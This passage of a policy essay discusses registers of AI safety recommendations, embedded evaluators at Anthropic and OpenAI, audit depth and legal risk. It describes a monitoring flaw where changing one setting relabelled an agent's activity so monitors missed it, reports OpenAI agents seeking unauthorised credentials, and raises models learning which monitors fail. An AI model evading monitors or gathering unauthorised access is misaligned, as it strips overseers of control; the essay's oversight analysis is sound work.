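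If Anthropic's staff noticed the May applications at the time, a blocking rule could have prevented those in August. If they didn't notice, the company needed better monitoring more than a register. A published review should therefore give both the date a problem happened and the date staff first learned of it.

The government may soon set its own deadlines. Hoefer writes that the White House task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm quickly, and that it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing an incident-reporting process.

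### Evaluators who work inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company, usually at its offices, with access to its systems, staff and documents. METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, one flaw METR found was that the monitors covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Changing a single setting relabelled an agent's activity, which meant the monitors no longer covered it.

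This finding would make a good entry in a register because there is an obvious way to test a fix. METR could change the same setting again and see whether the monitors still caught the agent. Someone without access to Anthropic's systems would have had little chance of finding the flaw or checking the fix.

In September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to having embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give outsiders "employee-like access". More than 100 people then signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to keep full editorial control and to refuse any payment that depends on their findings.

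On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations for a pilot: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their access is narrower than Altman's promise suggested. Apollo's evaluators can speak freely only to employees OpenAI approved in advance, and must involve the company before any substantive conversation with others. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

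Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the pilot is welcome but does not keep Altman's promise. That seems right, since an employee who needed permission to talk to most colleagues would have little of an employee's usual access. But Apollo Research has kept the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). This right is valuable because it should let readers learn what Apollo could not examine.

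Those limits can determine what an evaluator finds. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of July 7 to 13 in the Hugging Face case. That excluded the warning signs of late May and June, which would have shown the most about how the company handles safety findings.

Apollo's six people will stay at OpenAI for four months, which is too short for a six-month retest of anything the company fixes during their visit. OpenAI should either invite them back or let other evaluators repeat their tests. It should also let the evaluators read the whole register, including refused recommendations, and choose which entries to check.

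Charnock and colleagues prefer to have evaluators continuously present, partly because they could then follow each repair until it is finished and see whether it lasts. They would also make a senior employee accountable for the company's response to each recommendation, and send serious or unresolved concerns to a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter, listing recommendations the company had not addressed. The company would publish a list of the recommendations it intended to adopt, a plan for adopting them and regular updates on its progress.

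These proposals come closest to a full tracking system, and a company could adopt them without waiting for a law. But they include no rule that an unresolved finding stops anything. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings carry little weight in decisions about development.

### How thorough an audit should be

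Proposals from 2025 concentrated on internal auditors, who could check the register all year but work for the company. Brundage and colleagues focus on outside auditors and describe four levels of confidence in an audit's conclusions. At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks on one system and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they spend months gathering most of the evidence themselves. Brundage and colleagues recommend this second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The two highest levels, which would detect most or all deliberate deception, were not yet feasible when the paper was written in January 2026.

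An auditor at the lowest level could confirm that the register lists 28 of the 40 recommendations as closed. An auditor at the second level could repeat some of the tests and find that fewer had worked. Directors who commission an audit should know which kind they are getting, because the two reports might have the same title.

Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that an audit at the lowest level would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and one at the second level $1 million or more. They want boards to receive the full report even if the public sees only a summary. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they want the auditor to assume the worst about what it is withholding. They also suggest arbitration for disputes that the auditor and the company can't settle themselves. Arbitration would help with a register too, since a company and an evaluator will sometimes disagree about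 whether a fix has passed.

### Secrecy, lawsuits and paperwork

A register of unfixed weaknesses would be very useful to a thief. It could also help the company's own models, which might learn from it which monitors do not work. This second risk is realistic, because OpenAI's agents have already looked for credentials they were not authorised to have. The company should keep the register on a system that its agents cannot reach, and store technical details separately from the summaries that directors read. The register would then be less convenient to use, but harder to steal than the emails and chat messages that probably already describe the company's weaknesses.

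Lawyers will worry that the register proves what the company knew. An urgent entry left open for eight months before an accident, for example, would be very damaging evidence in court. Charnock and colleagues note that board minutes and incident reports may become subject to compelled disclosure once a company shares them with evaluators.

But a company that keeps no register still faces this risk, because its logs and emails can show that staff knew. The Delaware cases suggest that directors are safer with a recorded decision than with minutes that don't mention the issue. People may still write less candidly, or telephone instead. GovAI recommends that governments try out safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection for early and honest reports. Until those exist, a company that wants to know what is wrong with its systems will have to accept some legal risk.

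The paperwork is probably the easiest burden to control. If each recommendation took two hours to record and answer, eight to check and four to retest, putting all 40 through every stage would take 560 hours a quarter, slightly more than one person's full-time job. The repairs would take much longer, but the company would have to make them with or without a register.

If even that is too much, the company could check every urgent and serious entry but only one in five routine ones. If 30 of the 40 entries were routine, this would reduce the work to 272 hours. The company would have to report the routine entries separately, because most of them would be unchecked.

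The shortage of qualified engineers is a bigger problem than the hours testing takes. The people who can test a sandbox properly are often busy building the next one, and they may resent spending a week checking that a colleague's repair works. A company can hire more testers or pay outsiders, but it may have to delay a launch in the meantime.
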